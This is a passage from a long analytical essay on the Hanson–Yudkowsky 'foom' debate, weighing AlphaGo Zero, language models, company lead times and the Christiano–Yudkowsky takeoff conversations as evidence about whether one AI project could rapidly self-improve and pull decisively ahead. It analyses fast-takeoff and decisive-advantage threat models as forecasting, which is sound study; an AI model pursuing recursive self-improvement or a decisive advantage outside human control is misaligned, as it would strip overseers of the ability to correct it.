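When a commenter pressed him, he said he was treating the result as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1. How much that matters depends on how many tools are still missing, which the two men disagreed about. According to the 2023 review, Yudkowsky thought about ten more insights might be enough, perhaps only one or two. AlphaGo Zero could be a tenth of the remaining distance if ten tools are missing, but only 0.05% if two thousand are. Each man could therefore update correctly from his own starting point, and they could still disagree as much as before.

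Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a big terrorist attack. The attack is technically evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every day without an attack is evidence of the opposite, and the whole record may leave the estimated trend unchanged.

Hanson counted the program as one more tool added to the N that already existed. The best reply was that DeepMind had instead improved a working program by removing parts. That should be unusual if, as Hanson argues, capability comes from managing many parts.

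Another commenter thought AlphaGo Zero was about the third or fourth data point, because neural networks had already replaced specialised methods in image recognition and had learned to play Atari games. Suppose each such result is 1.3 times as likely if intelligence is simple. One result would raise a 25% belief in simplicity to 30%, and four independent ones would raise it to 49%. The results were not fully independent, since all of them used similar networks on similar chips, so the right figure is between 30% and 49%.

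A commenter who leaned towards Hanson instead attributed the run of successes to neural networks having recently become practical and researchers naturally trying the simplest applications first. After that, researchers would have to make progress as other software engineers do, by joining more subsystems and covering more special cases. The commenter who had counted three or four data points conceded that neural networks had not had comparable successes at unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data.

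Yudkowsky complained to the podcaster Sam Harris that Hanson's theory might never be refuted before the world ended. Hanson quoted this in a 2018 post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, and responded with a test of whether AI research advances in unusually large steps. The commenter who leaned towards Hanson proposed two tests of whether general intelligence is simple. One was whether scientists would confidently agree that the human brain is simple and homogeneous. The other was whether long-run data would show AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

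### What "simple" measures

The second test needs a measure of complexity, and commenters pointed out that "simple" and "general" mean nothing without a standard of comparison. For example, a convolutional network of the kind AlphaGo used is complicated compared with linear regression but simple compared with AlphaGo as a whole.

One commenter proposed measuring simplicity by the length of the instructions. The human genome is about 770 megabytes, and we share 98.8% of it with chimpanzees, so about 9 megabytes separate the two species. That suggests the instructions for turning an ape's brain into a human one needn't be very long. Another commenter objected that a genome works only in combination with the chemistry that reads it. Someone could write a program that takes a list of numbers and returns frames of *Pirates of the Caribbean*, but that wouldn't mean the numbers alone encode the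 film.

The instructions for building a mind can be much simpler than the mind they produce. An AlphaGo network has the same design before training and after ten million games, but it can play well only after training. Similarly, an adult brain is far more complicated than the genes it grew from. Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible if it is about the instructions, and Hanson's if it is about the finished mind, which he thought would consist mostly of complex detail.

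Both claims can be true. If they are, takeoff speed depends on how the system acquires its detail. Hanson expected a large market of specialised firms to build that detail piece by piece. If a short program can learn it from data in a few months, one firm may not need that market, even though the finished system is extremely complex.

### What language models did to the argument

Language models provided the kind of evidence the commenters had asked for. OpenAI's GPT models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Neural networks had seemed weak at this kind of learning, which doesn't need labels. The same trained network can answer questions, translate and write programs, so it is general in a sense that AlphaGo Zero was not.

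Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reread the 2017 essay in 2020 and commented that much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He noted that a very simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power had beaten many kinds of specialised programs without extra training for each task, and that a year later the model had become substantially better just by getting bigger. He was less sure that OpenAI had pulled far ahead, because GPT-3 did not beat the best specialised programs on many tasks. In 2021 he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of other general models.

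Yudkowsky also counted language models as support. In 2021 he said reality had turned out to be much further from Hanson's position than his own was, and that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs to generalise. He remembered telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can design cars. The 2023 reviewer searched the book of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI would work across many fields, and that a few insights separated existing programs from it. The reviewer thought neither was a clear prediction that simple architectures would generalise.

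Simple designs have become more general as they have grown, which is still closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Hanson did. But the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated content Hanson had said would matter. The review notes that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, listed more authors for data (18) than for architecture. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human knowledge, but GPT-4's training suggests that the most general programs need it, at least when people first build them.

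The reviewer also cites DeepMind's StarCraft II program and OpenAI Five as later game programs that needed human data to get started. This is true of the StarCraft program, but OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 from self-play without human games, guided by detailed rewards that its makers wrote. The evidence from games is therefore mixed, and the evidence from language is much stronger.

In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc, a database of facts about the world that people entered by hand, and thought that serious AI projects would want to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world, and today's leading models don't use it. Hanson was right that content would matter, but wrong that programs would get it by importing a hand-built database.

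Yudkowsky was wrong about computing power. During the debate, he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. Hanson said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes well what happened next. By September 2016, Yudkowsky found it terrifying that so much computing power made crude training methods work at all.

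Some people therefore say that language models contradict both men, rather than supporting a position between theirs. Judging by what the two men wrote, that seems the fairest reading, because the learning program is short, as Yudkowsky expected, but it works only with computing power and human knowledge on a scale he thought unnecessary. Nearly everyone's use of the transformer can even count as evidence for both men, since Hanson predicted that AI designs would converge on a standard, as most technologies do, and the transformer is also one simple design that does many jobs, as Yudkowsky expected.

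The result also made the path to superintelligence in Yudkowsky's own scenario less direct. He said in 2021 that scaling alone might take a system to human level or somewhat beyond, without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He also found it more plausible than before that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before a foom.

### Hanson after the language models

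Hanson conceded part of the point in May 2022, writing in *Foom Update* that recent systems with relatively simple architectures and basic algorithms were impressive in both their performance and their range of tasks. He thought this suggested that architecture substantially influences performance, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI systems. He still called the systems weak evidence about advanced general AI, which he thought was a long way off. They had done basically no self-improvement, and the best of them was not much better than the second or third best.

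In his March 2023 post *AI Risk Again*, written after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, he kept to the same position. He expected innovations to stay small compared with the world economy, as they nearly always have, and counted only three exceptions in human history, those behind the human, farming and industrial revolutions. In a note added on 7 March, he considered the claim that models which predict the next piece of text will match people once they have enough data and hardware. Without disputing the claim there, he answered that such a model still could not foom unless it was highly competent at designing and testing new system architectures, and that even this might not be enough.

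This position is weaker than his 2017 one. He said then that a few simple tools would not be enough for general AI because broad ability needs complex combinations. In the 2023 note, he leaves open that one simple method might be enough for human-level performance, and defends only the claim that a sudden takeoff would not follow. Someone who came to think a simple method more likely to be enough because of GPT-3 could accept the note without changing their mind about a sudden takeoff.

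### Tools and training stages in newer systems

AI systems have since gained more parts. Companies usually train a model to predict text, then use examples and ratings from people to teach it to follow instructions, and then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The finished model may use software that other people wrote to search the web, run code and keep notes. These systems look more like Hanson's complex combinations than a single network did in 2020.

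The ARC-AGI-3 results also support him, because the harness around a model changed its score so much. Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, which had not made the model, so this was a small case of one firm supplying a part for another firm's system. But the few features that raised Astra's score mostly helped it remember its earlier reasoning. They contained no knowledge of any particular game, so they are general tools too.

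Whether a system's use of tools makes it complex depends on what chooses the tools. One commenter in 2017 compared the mind to a toolbox, in which each tool does a narrow job and none can build a wardrobe until a carpenter combines them. Another disagreed, arguing that people never evolved separate abilities for physics, chemistry and programming, but got all of them from one set of more basic abilities. In current systems the tools are separate, but a single general network decides when to run a program or open a web page, and how to combine the tools. That fits Yudkowsky's view better than a collection of specialised modules would.

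Training is also complex. Developers adjust the mixture of code, languages and scientific papers by trial and error. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to hundreds of small changes. A critic of the 2023 review replied that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy fixes, which developers remove once they understand it better. The critic bet that a much simpler program would match GPT-4 within two or three years.

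Go followed that pattern, since AlphaGo Zero had far fewer parts than the version that beat Lee Sedol 19 months earlier. Language models are harder to compare because the leading companies don't publish full designs. The complexity of a 2026 system would be good evidence for Hanson's view if simpler rivals kept failing to catch up with it over several years. So far, it may only mean that companies built their systems in a hurry.

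Some people who believe intelligence is simple think language models are the wrong example to argue about. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that will produce a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI than today's. Its evidence is the human brain, which already does what the undiscovered method would do. A critic answered that each of the main mechanisms in current models can be described in a paragraph or a page, so it is hard to see how much simpler a core could be. A new method could still need much less data and computing power without being any simpler. On the view in *Foom & Doom 1*, neither AlphaGo Zero nor GPT-3 used the method that matters, and their success is only indirect evidence that such a method exists.

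## Whether one company's leap at Go means AI advances in large jumps

Even if one simple method is enough for general AI, several companies might find it at about the same time. The takeoff Yudkowsky expected also requires one project to get far ahead of the rest, and he thought AlphaGo showed how that could happen. He made this argument in a Facebook post that he wrote after AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol and published while it was winning the third.

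### One insight and no trading

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, argued that AlphaGo matched what he had called local progress in his 2008 debate with Hanson. DeepMind had a big insight and jumped far ahead of everyone else, even though it had published how the October version worked. Hanson had expected AI firms to trade specialised parts with one another. As far as Yudkowsky knew, DeepMind had not worked with any company that sold Go programs, and had used very little of the detailed tuning that made the best open-source programs strong. It mostly started from scratch, keeping the well-known idea of Monte Carlo tree search.

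Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson in 2008 that no AI companies traded parts, and Hanson answering that this would change once AI stopped being terrible. By 2016 AI was less terrible, but Yudkowsky saw no sign of the change. He also pointed to DeepMind's Atari program, which learned dozens of games from the pixels on the screen, so DeepMind didn't need a different expert for each game.

He was right that DeepMind bought no parts, but by employing Silver and Huang it got much of what the computer Go community knew.

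The speed of the improvement also struck Yudkowsky. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky tweeted that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to Mars being overpopulated, referring to the time between the wins over Fan Hui and Lee. He expected something similar to happen later with a more general algorithm, in which a company would get an exciting result, put a lot of researchers and computing power into it, and have something much bigger five months later. He expected the jumps to grow because each new insight could run on more hardware, and wrote that "we're not even in the recursive regime yet", referring to the stage at which AI improves itself.

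By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo gained 595 Elo points in the five months before its match with Lee Sedol, about seven times the earlier rate of 200 a year. New chips probably account for some of the speedup. The October version was already within two stones of Lee, so even at the old rate it would have caught up with him in under two years.

### How long programs stay near human level

Yudkowsky explained such short gaps by arguing that human ability covers a tiny part of the possible range. He thought an AI is nearly always far stupider or far smarter than a human, and passes through the human range quickly. In his account, programs were about as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January". While the first game against Lee was still in doubt, he tweeted that a 3–2 result for either side would surprise him most. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, so it would have been a coincidence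 for the program to be level with Lee just then.

The match ended 4–1, as he would have expected, but this is fairly weak evidence that the program was much stronger than Lee. Two equal players would finish 3–2 about 62% of the time. With the 240-point lead implied by DeepMind's later rating, the chance is 26%. A more lopsided result than 3–2 is therefore only about twice as likely with that lead as between equals.

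A week is also much too short. If AlphaGo improved steadily between October and March, it took a little over three months to go from 200 points below Lee to 200 points above him, which raised its chance of beating him in a single game from 24% to 76%. Yudkowsky's date was only slightly late, since steady improvement would have brought AlphaGo level with Lee in early January.

The answer also depends on where the human range begins. It is narrow if it runs from a professional to the champion, but very wide if it starts with a beginner. During the three decades of steady progress before AlphaGo, Go programs were stronger than some people and weaker than others. A narrow range doesn't imply lumpy progress, because a program that improves steadily will still seem to shoot past people whose abilities are close together.

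General AI has to surpass people at many tasks, which may happen at very different times. Programs overtook the best Go players in 2016. Ten years later, the research organisation Epoch AI had models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they did. But the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose from almost nothing to above the estimated human average in six months. AI can therefore cross the human range quickly on one test while taking decades to cross it on all of them.

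### The loss in game 4

AlphaGo lost the fourth game the day after Yudkowsky's post, and he added a note at the top saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated it. The loss did most damage to his account of the program's style, because some of its odd moves in that game were simply bad. Professionals had thought the first two games looked even, or good for Lee, until late, but Yudkowsky suspected that Lee had been losing slowly all along. AlphaGo tries to maximize its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so people who judge a game by territory could miss its lead. He thought that when professionals called its moves mistakes, they should conclude that the moves were better than they looked.

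He concluded that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He admitted that the Kasparov Window, his name for the stage when a machine is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can understand and exploit, "may be generally wider than I thought". A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, called the talk of bugs nonsense and said that AlphaGo was only somewhat better than Lee, who had played better that day.

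The commenter was probably right about the size of the lead. Yudkowsky had suggested that AlphaGo might win even if Lee had a one-stone handicap, but 240 points is worth about one stone, so that match would have been roughly even. A program that wins 80% of its games has a 67% chance of losing at least one game in a five-game match, compared with 5% for a program that wins 99%. AlphaGo's loss to Lee was therefore about 14 times as likely if its lead was modest.

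But Yudkowsky was right that a program can be superhuman and still have bugs, and in Go this stage has lasted years. Seven years after the match, Pelrine could beat KataGo with the ring trick, although KataGo was much stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee. People may therefore be able to beat an AI long after it has passed them in ordinary conditions, so going from human level to unbeatable may take longer than Yudkowsky's week. He expected this stage only where AI does little or nothing to improve itself.

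### Products and nations

Hanson replied that month on Overcoming Bias with a post called *How Different AGI Software?*. He agreed that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a product much better in one step. Such steps are rare, and most of the value comes from many small improvements that people find through detailed practice, but he saw nothing unusual in one happening at Go.

No single innovation matters much to a nation's growth, because a nation contains a great many teams working on different things. A firm can do well while keeping its methods secret, but a nation would badly hurt itself by shutting out ideas from abroad. Hanson thought software followed the same pattern. Large teams build broad software, such as operating systems, with tools they share with many other developers, and one innovation changes its overall performance less than it would change a small program's.

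He then argued that general AI would resemble a nation in the breadth of its abilities, while a Go program is about as broad as an ordinary software product. On this view, DeepMind's leap was the kind of lump people should expect from a product, and is little evidence about whether a system as broad as a nation could leap ahead too.

This argument works only if the parts of the broad system improve independently. Suppose one product's yearly improvement has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If 10,000 products improve independently, the standard deviation of their average is only 0.5 points (50 / √10,000). But if each pair of products has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all use the same method, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below about 16 points (50 × √0.1), however many products there are. Yudkowsky's "insight" is a method that improves many abilities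 at once, so it would make their improvements highly correlated. Hanson agreed that some innovations are more general than others, but thought very general ones contribute little of the total progress.

Gains on different tasks are more correlated for language models than they were for the products Hanson had in mind, because one training run changes a model's ability at many tasks. The correlation still isn't close to 1, since GPT-6 Astra gained a lot on ARC-AGI-3 but almost nothing in life sciences.

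One commenter on Hanson's post suggested that a single ambitious team might still get far ahead by combining the solutions once researchers had solved many of the separate tasks. Someone asked in reply why that team would be much further ahead than others doing the same thing. Another commenter gave Google's lead in internet search as an example of a company getting far ahead, though the gap had since narrowed. A commercial argument against a lasting lead was that if AlphaGo had designed houses, nobody would have paid more for it than the cost of building their own version, which would have been fairly low because DeepMind had used few resources.

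### The data Hanson asked for

Hanson thought people who expected a foom should collect data on software projects and innovations, recording each one's scope, cost, added value and team size, and how much the team shared. They would then have to find a group of AI programs with unusually broad and lumpy gains. The same data could give a rough probability that one small team would control a large part of the first general AI. AlphaGo would count as a large gain with a very narrow scope, so it wouldn't help Yudkowsky much, because he needed examples that were both large and broad.

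One commenter gave an example of what such data might look like, from another board game, Arimaa. A program had recently beaten the best human player, and its developer had published how much each change contributed. The program gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 each, a few added between 25 and 35, and many others added less. The two largest changes therefore account for about 40% of the gain, which is lumpier than a long series of equal steps, but no single change accounts for most of it.

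In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested a quicker test that uses a paper's citation count as a measure of its importance. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields have almost the same distribution. If AI research were unusually lumpy, the top few machine learning papers should get a larger share of their field's citations than the top papers in other fields do. Hanson expected that they would not, but his post did not include the calculation.

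An ordinary result would be weak evidence for his view. Researchers tend to cite papers that others have already cited, which could produce the same curve in every field regardless of how large the discoveries were. Hanson considered a version of this problem, in which citations depend only on a paper's rank within its field, but thought it unlikely. An unusual result would be stronger evidence against his view, because he had predicted there wouldn't be one.

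Commenters on Overcoming Bias raised other objections. One thought that companies keep their most important advances secret, so citations would miss them. Someone replied that people who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results. Another commenter compared AI to the first nuclear bomb, whose yield went from zero to 22 kilotons after a series of improvements that had produced no explosion. If general AI has a threshold like this, research could advance in small steps while its effects arrive all at once, and citations would show only the small steps.

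In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson called AlphaGo a lump. He admitted that it didn't fit the idea that all teams progress equally at all times, but thought it was consistent with the lumpiness of the previous 70 years of computing. He also explained how lumpiness affects timelines. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 10% over the next 20 years. If it takes two such discoveries in sequence, with the same total average wait, the 20-year chance falls to 1.8%, and with five it falls to about 0.02%. Hanson thought progress came in many pieces and that researchers could see they were a long way off, so he put human-level AI at least a century away.

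He named several things that would change his mind:

- Two large lumps in a row, which he had called stronger evidence than one in 2018.
- Experiments in which researchers vary a system's architecture and the effort they put into it. If a better architecture makes a system 10% better, nobody will leap ahead. If it makes a system 10 or 100 times better, somebody could.
- A large architectural difference between human and ape brains, which he thought the research did not show.
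- A change in how quickly computers take over tasks in American jobs. Ratings of about 800 types of job over 20 years showed little change in which jobs people automated or in the effects on pay and employment.

The best candidate for an important new method since then is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. The method more than doubled the rate of progress, a much larger effect than Hanson's 10% but well short of a factor of 10. This isn't the experiment he described, though, because companies were also increasing their spending on computing power.

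### How long any company has held the lead

The index also shows how long general AI systems stay in the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the jumps between leaders have become more frequent but smaller.

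Epoch AI counts models, though, and a new leading model often comes from the same company as the one it replaces. Yudkowsky's claim is about companies, so the table combines consecutive leading models from the same company, using Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Company | Leading models | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 – February 2024 | 352 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 – March 2025 | 194 |
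| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March – April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | April – November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November – December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 – at least June 2026 | over 180 |

The table leaves out February to September 2024, when Anthropic led twice, with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From September 2024 until June 2026, OpenAI led for all but about six weeks. That record looks much more like dominance by one company than the count of 17 changes of leader suggests.

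GPT-5.5 Pro had only a small lead when OpenAI released it in April 2026. It scored 161.3, about 5 points more than Anthropic's best model at the time, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 161.0 just 47 days later. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, but Epoch AI's later estimates put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead again. Epoch AI names a new leader after any increase, even one well within its margin of error.

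Companies further behind the leaders also trail by much less than the gap in Go, where AlphaGo Zero was about 14 years of ordinary progress ahead of other developers' 2015 programs. Epoch AI found that the best models anyone can download have been about four months behind the leaders on average since January 2026. In a separate comparison, it found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14 months.

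Newer results show the same pattern. By mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI responded on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists scores on that index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

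So far, Yudkowsky has been more right about whether AI companies would trade parts of their systems than about whether one company would get far ahead. The leading companies still build their own models instead of assembling them from parts that other firms sell, but this hasn't put any of them years ahead. Hanson correctly expected that no team would get very far ahead, but he thought this would happen because firms would share their work widely. Companies seem to catch up even when their rivals keep many details secret.

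### Systems that improve themselves

Yudkowsky could answer that none of this tests his main claim, because he expected the largest jumps once AI could improve itself. A commenter on Hanson's citation post similarly suggested that if progress isn't lumpy yet, perhaps AI hasn't reached that threshold. The best reply was that citing AlphaGo Zero as evidence of a new lumpiness implies that AI has already reached some relevant threshold. It is inconsistent to discount the short leads of 2024 to 2026 as too early but count a Go program from 2017, which was no closer to designing its own successor.

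OpenAI now thinks its models have started to matter for AI research. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model with a "high" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI has no visible lead, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index that same week. But faster research would take months to produce a better model, so the comparison is too early to mean much.

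Self-improvement lengthens a lead only if the leader gains more from it than its rivals do. Suppose a company is three months ahead and its AI triples the speed of its research, while a rival's weaker AI only doubles the rival's speed. After a year, the leader has made three years of progress at the old pace and the rival has made two, so the lead has grown from three months to fifteen. If both companies triple their speed, the lead is still three months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now make in one month.

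Whether rivals keep up with a leading company depends partly on whether it sells its best tools. OpenAI's staff use GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside Astra, for everyday work, and anyone else can pay to use it too, which helps rivals keep up. A company that kept its strongest system to itself could build a lead that wouldn't appear in public rankings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it. Epoch AI's table lists an early version of this model without a score, so the index doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic was.

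How much the short leads should change someone's mind depends on when they think one company would pull ahead. They might give the one-company view a 25% chance, and think four years without a runaway leader had a 40% chance if that view is right and an 80% chance if Hanson's is. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and their belief should fall to 14%. If they instead think the one-company view applies only after AI can improve itself, the four years were equally likely on both views, and their belief should stay at 25%. But in that case AlphaGo shouldn't have raised it either.

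## Whether a leap in a neglected game predicts a leap in a large industry

AlphaGo may have leapt ahead because almost nobody else was putting much effort into Go. Christiano made this case against Yudkowsky in two written conversations in September 2021. If he is right, a company can get far ahead on a neglected problem, but will find that much harder in general AI, where its rivals are spending billions.

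### What a large team can buy

In the first conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how to measure progress at Go. Christiano suggested looking at how Elo ratings rise with research spending as well as with time, and then at what happens when a large team at DeepMind replaces a single programmer. He hadn't drawn the curve, but he thought most reasonable curves would have roughly predicted AlphaGo Zero.

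Suppose every tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of points to a program's strength. AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 was about ten times the size of the pair who built Facebook's Go program, so DeepMind could get a tenfold increase by moving a few people onto the project. In 2021 Christiano estimated that spending on AI research was about $10 billion a year. A tenfold increase would bring that to $100 billion a year, and no company could do that without its rivals noticing.

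Christiano expected spending to reach trillions before AI transformed the world, but he didn't think it took that much to prevent a leap like AlphaGo's. A field only has to get past the stage at which one programmer can hold the record. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from a total of $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo had come out of a large industry too. Companies were investing billions in better software in 2015, but no other medium-sized team with a big company's hardware was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He thought new technologies often appear in areas with too little investment for two groups to be doing the same work. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of world spending on transport, and the first nuclear reactor for a tiny share of spending on military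 research. A trillion-dollar AI industry could likewise contain a strange prototype that nobody else is working on.

In the second conversation, a week later, Christiano answered that you can't infer anything about Go from overall investment in software, because hardly any of it went to Go. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on a stronger claim, that hardly anybody will be working on gaining a decisive advantage through AI. That is less plausible, because a decisive advantage is worth far more than a Go title.

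Whether Go was neglected depends on how broadly you define the field, and it is easy to choose a definition afterwards that suits the result. But the game AI experts who expected that a concerted effort by a company would speed up progress at Go held a version of Christiano's account before the result.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that Christiano's view assumes an industry with no secrets left. He took the term from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses "secret" to mean something that people could find out but few have. To rule out a leap, everyone would have to know which path leads to general AI and how much it would pay, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial part before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky doubted that investors are this alert even in stock markets, where far more people can take part. Shares were falling sharply that week amid trouble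 at Evergrande, a Chinese property company, that he had been reading about for several weeks. Christiano noted that the market as a whole had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday, and told readers to draw their own lesson.

Heavy spending doesn't always close a gap, either. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had an advantage over competitors that were investing billions. Christiano himself thought Nvidia was selling its GPUs at about ten times their cost. He explained that this lead had historically not been worth much because Nvidia had sold GPUs mostly for games, and he thought Google was catching up quickly. These leads are real, but TSMC's was a few years at most, whereas AlphaGo Zero was about 14 years ahead of other developers' 2015 programs.

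### What a precursor guarantees

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI will change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He noted, for example, that AlphaGo broke the trend even though very little of it was new, counting everything that went into it, including the matrix arithmetic, the standard parts of neural networks and the chips. He argued that a program with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas doesn't have to play 95% as well. He also could not think of an earlier digital currency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

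A nuclear reactor shows how a small change can have a large effect. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and the multiplication factor k is the average number that go on to split another atom. Starting from one neutron, the expected number after n generations is k^n. After 10,000 generations, that is about 0.00005 if k is 0.999 and about 22,000 if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky noted that an almost critical reactor existed about an hour before the first critical one at the University of Chicago. He thinks AI that improves AI has a similar threshold, below which each improvement leads to less than one more.

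Christiano agreed that thresholds are common in individual AI projects. A network may fail to train at all until somebody adds the right technique to keep its numbers stable. But he thought this rarely happens to the best system in a field, because its makers have already found the easy improvements. His claim was about what systems can do, not which ideas they contain. He argued that if some AI can foom in a day, another AI could have done it in a month years earlier, so the slower one would have gone first.

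Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to foom halves every year. At that rate, it takes five years to get from a month to a day, and 13 years to get from two years to two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to foom in two hours, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. Cotra tried to state their disagreement. Today's systems would never foom however long they ran, so at some point the time needed must drop from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expects the first finite number to be fairly small, while Christiano expects it to be large and then shrink.

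Go partly supports each of them. AlphaGo had slightly weaker precursors, since the version that beat Fan Hui was within two stones of Lee Sedol. But DeepMind built that version too, and the best program from anyone else was several stones weaker. Christiano's argument requires precursors from different companies, because otherwise one project can still get far ahead of the rest.

### Chimpanzees, elephants and birds

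Yudkowsky's favourite example of a precursor without the effect is the chimpanzee, which he thinks has at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of our influence on the world. Christiano had already argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. In the second conversation, he added that humans and chimpanzees probably differ mostly in brain size.

Yudkowsky answered that an elephant's brain weighs three to four times as much as a person's. Christiano thought elephants mostly need big brains to run big bodies, and both he and Cotra believed elephants had far fewer connections between neurons than people. Yudkowsky replied that, if so, adding connections would have been a much smaller relative burden for an elephant than for our ancestors. If brain size were enough, elephants or dinosaurs should have developed humanlike intelligence before we did. He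 concluded that early humans must have had better algorithms, which made a larger brain worthwhile.

Christiano's counterexample was birds, which are clever despite having small brains that use little energy. Evolution evidently misses some easy ways to increase intelligence, so its failure to produce highly intelligent elephants proves little. He also noted that brains had been growing faster and faster among birds and primates long before humans appeared, so the cause must predate the split between humans and chimpanzees.

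When Cotra asked for evidence of a major new algorithm after that split, Yudkowsky said his model did not strongly require one, because natural selection is gradual enough that he would expect the last common ancestor to have had 95% of what mattered. The example is therefore weaker evidence that one late insight can change everything. It is still good evidence that the effects can arrive late and all at once, because our ancestors' brains grew for millions of years before they made much difference to the planet.

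### Inventions and industries

Christiano expected AI to develop the way computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost everything else had, and thought Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether general AI is more like an invention or like the performance of a whole industry. An invention either works or doesn't, but an industry's output is the sum of many small things, so no single improvement can change it much.

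Christiano accepted this description, but said that inventions start small and turn into industries as they become important. He thought deep learning was already an industry, because most new ideas improved results no more than a modest increase in model size would. For example, he believed that the design the transformer replaced, if carefully tuned, would need only about three times as much computing power to do as well. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result was halving in a little over a year, so a factor of three would equal about two years of progress. Yudkowsky had not examined the figure and was sceptical of it.

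Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in the same way about the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane. Yudkowsky emphasised that the brothers' earlier prototypes were not working aeroplanes that just flew 80% slower. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, which was also why so few people were working on it.

The atomic bomb was the hardest case for Christiano, who thought it more extreme than almost any other example. He noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of world munitions spending. He thought the bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to significantly improve destruction per dollar, and that even then the improvement would not have been absurdly large. Yudkowsky suspected that this kind of accounting could make anything look ordinary. Even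 nuclear weapons may follow a smooth line if you divide all the destruction by the industry's total spending.

He had a similar complaint about forecasts. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky had read this as a mistaken forecast of human-level AI around 2010. Christiano thought the book put human-level AI at around 2030, and suggested that by Yudkowsky's own expectations this made Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. They disagreed about the date of human-level AI implied by the book, even though its graph of computing power was accurate.

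### How often technologies have jumped

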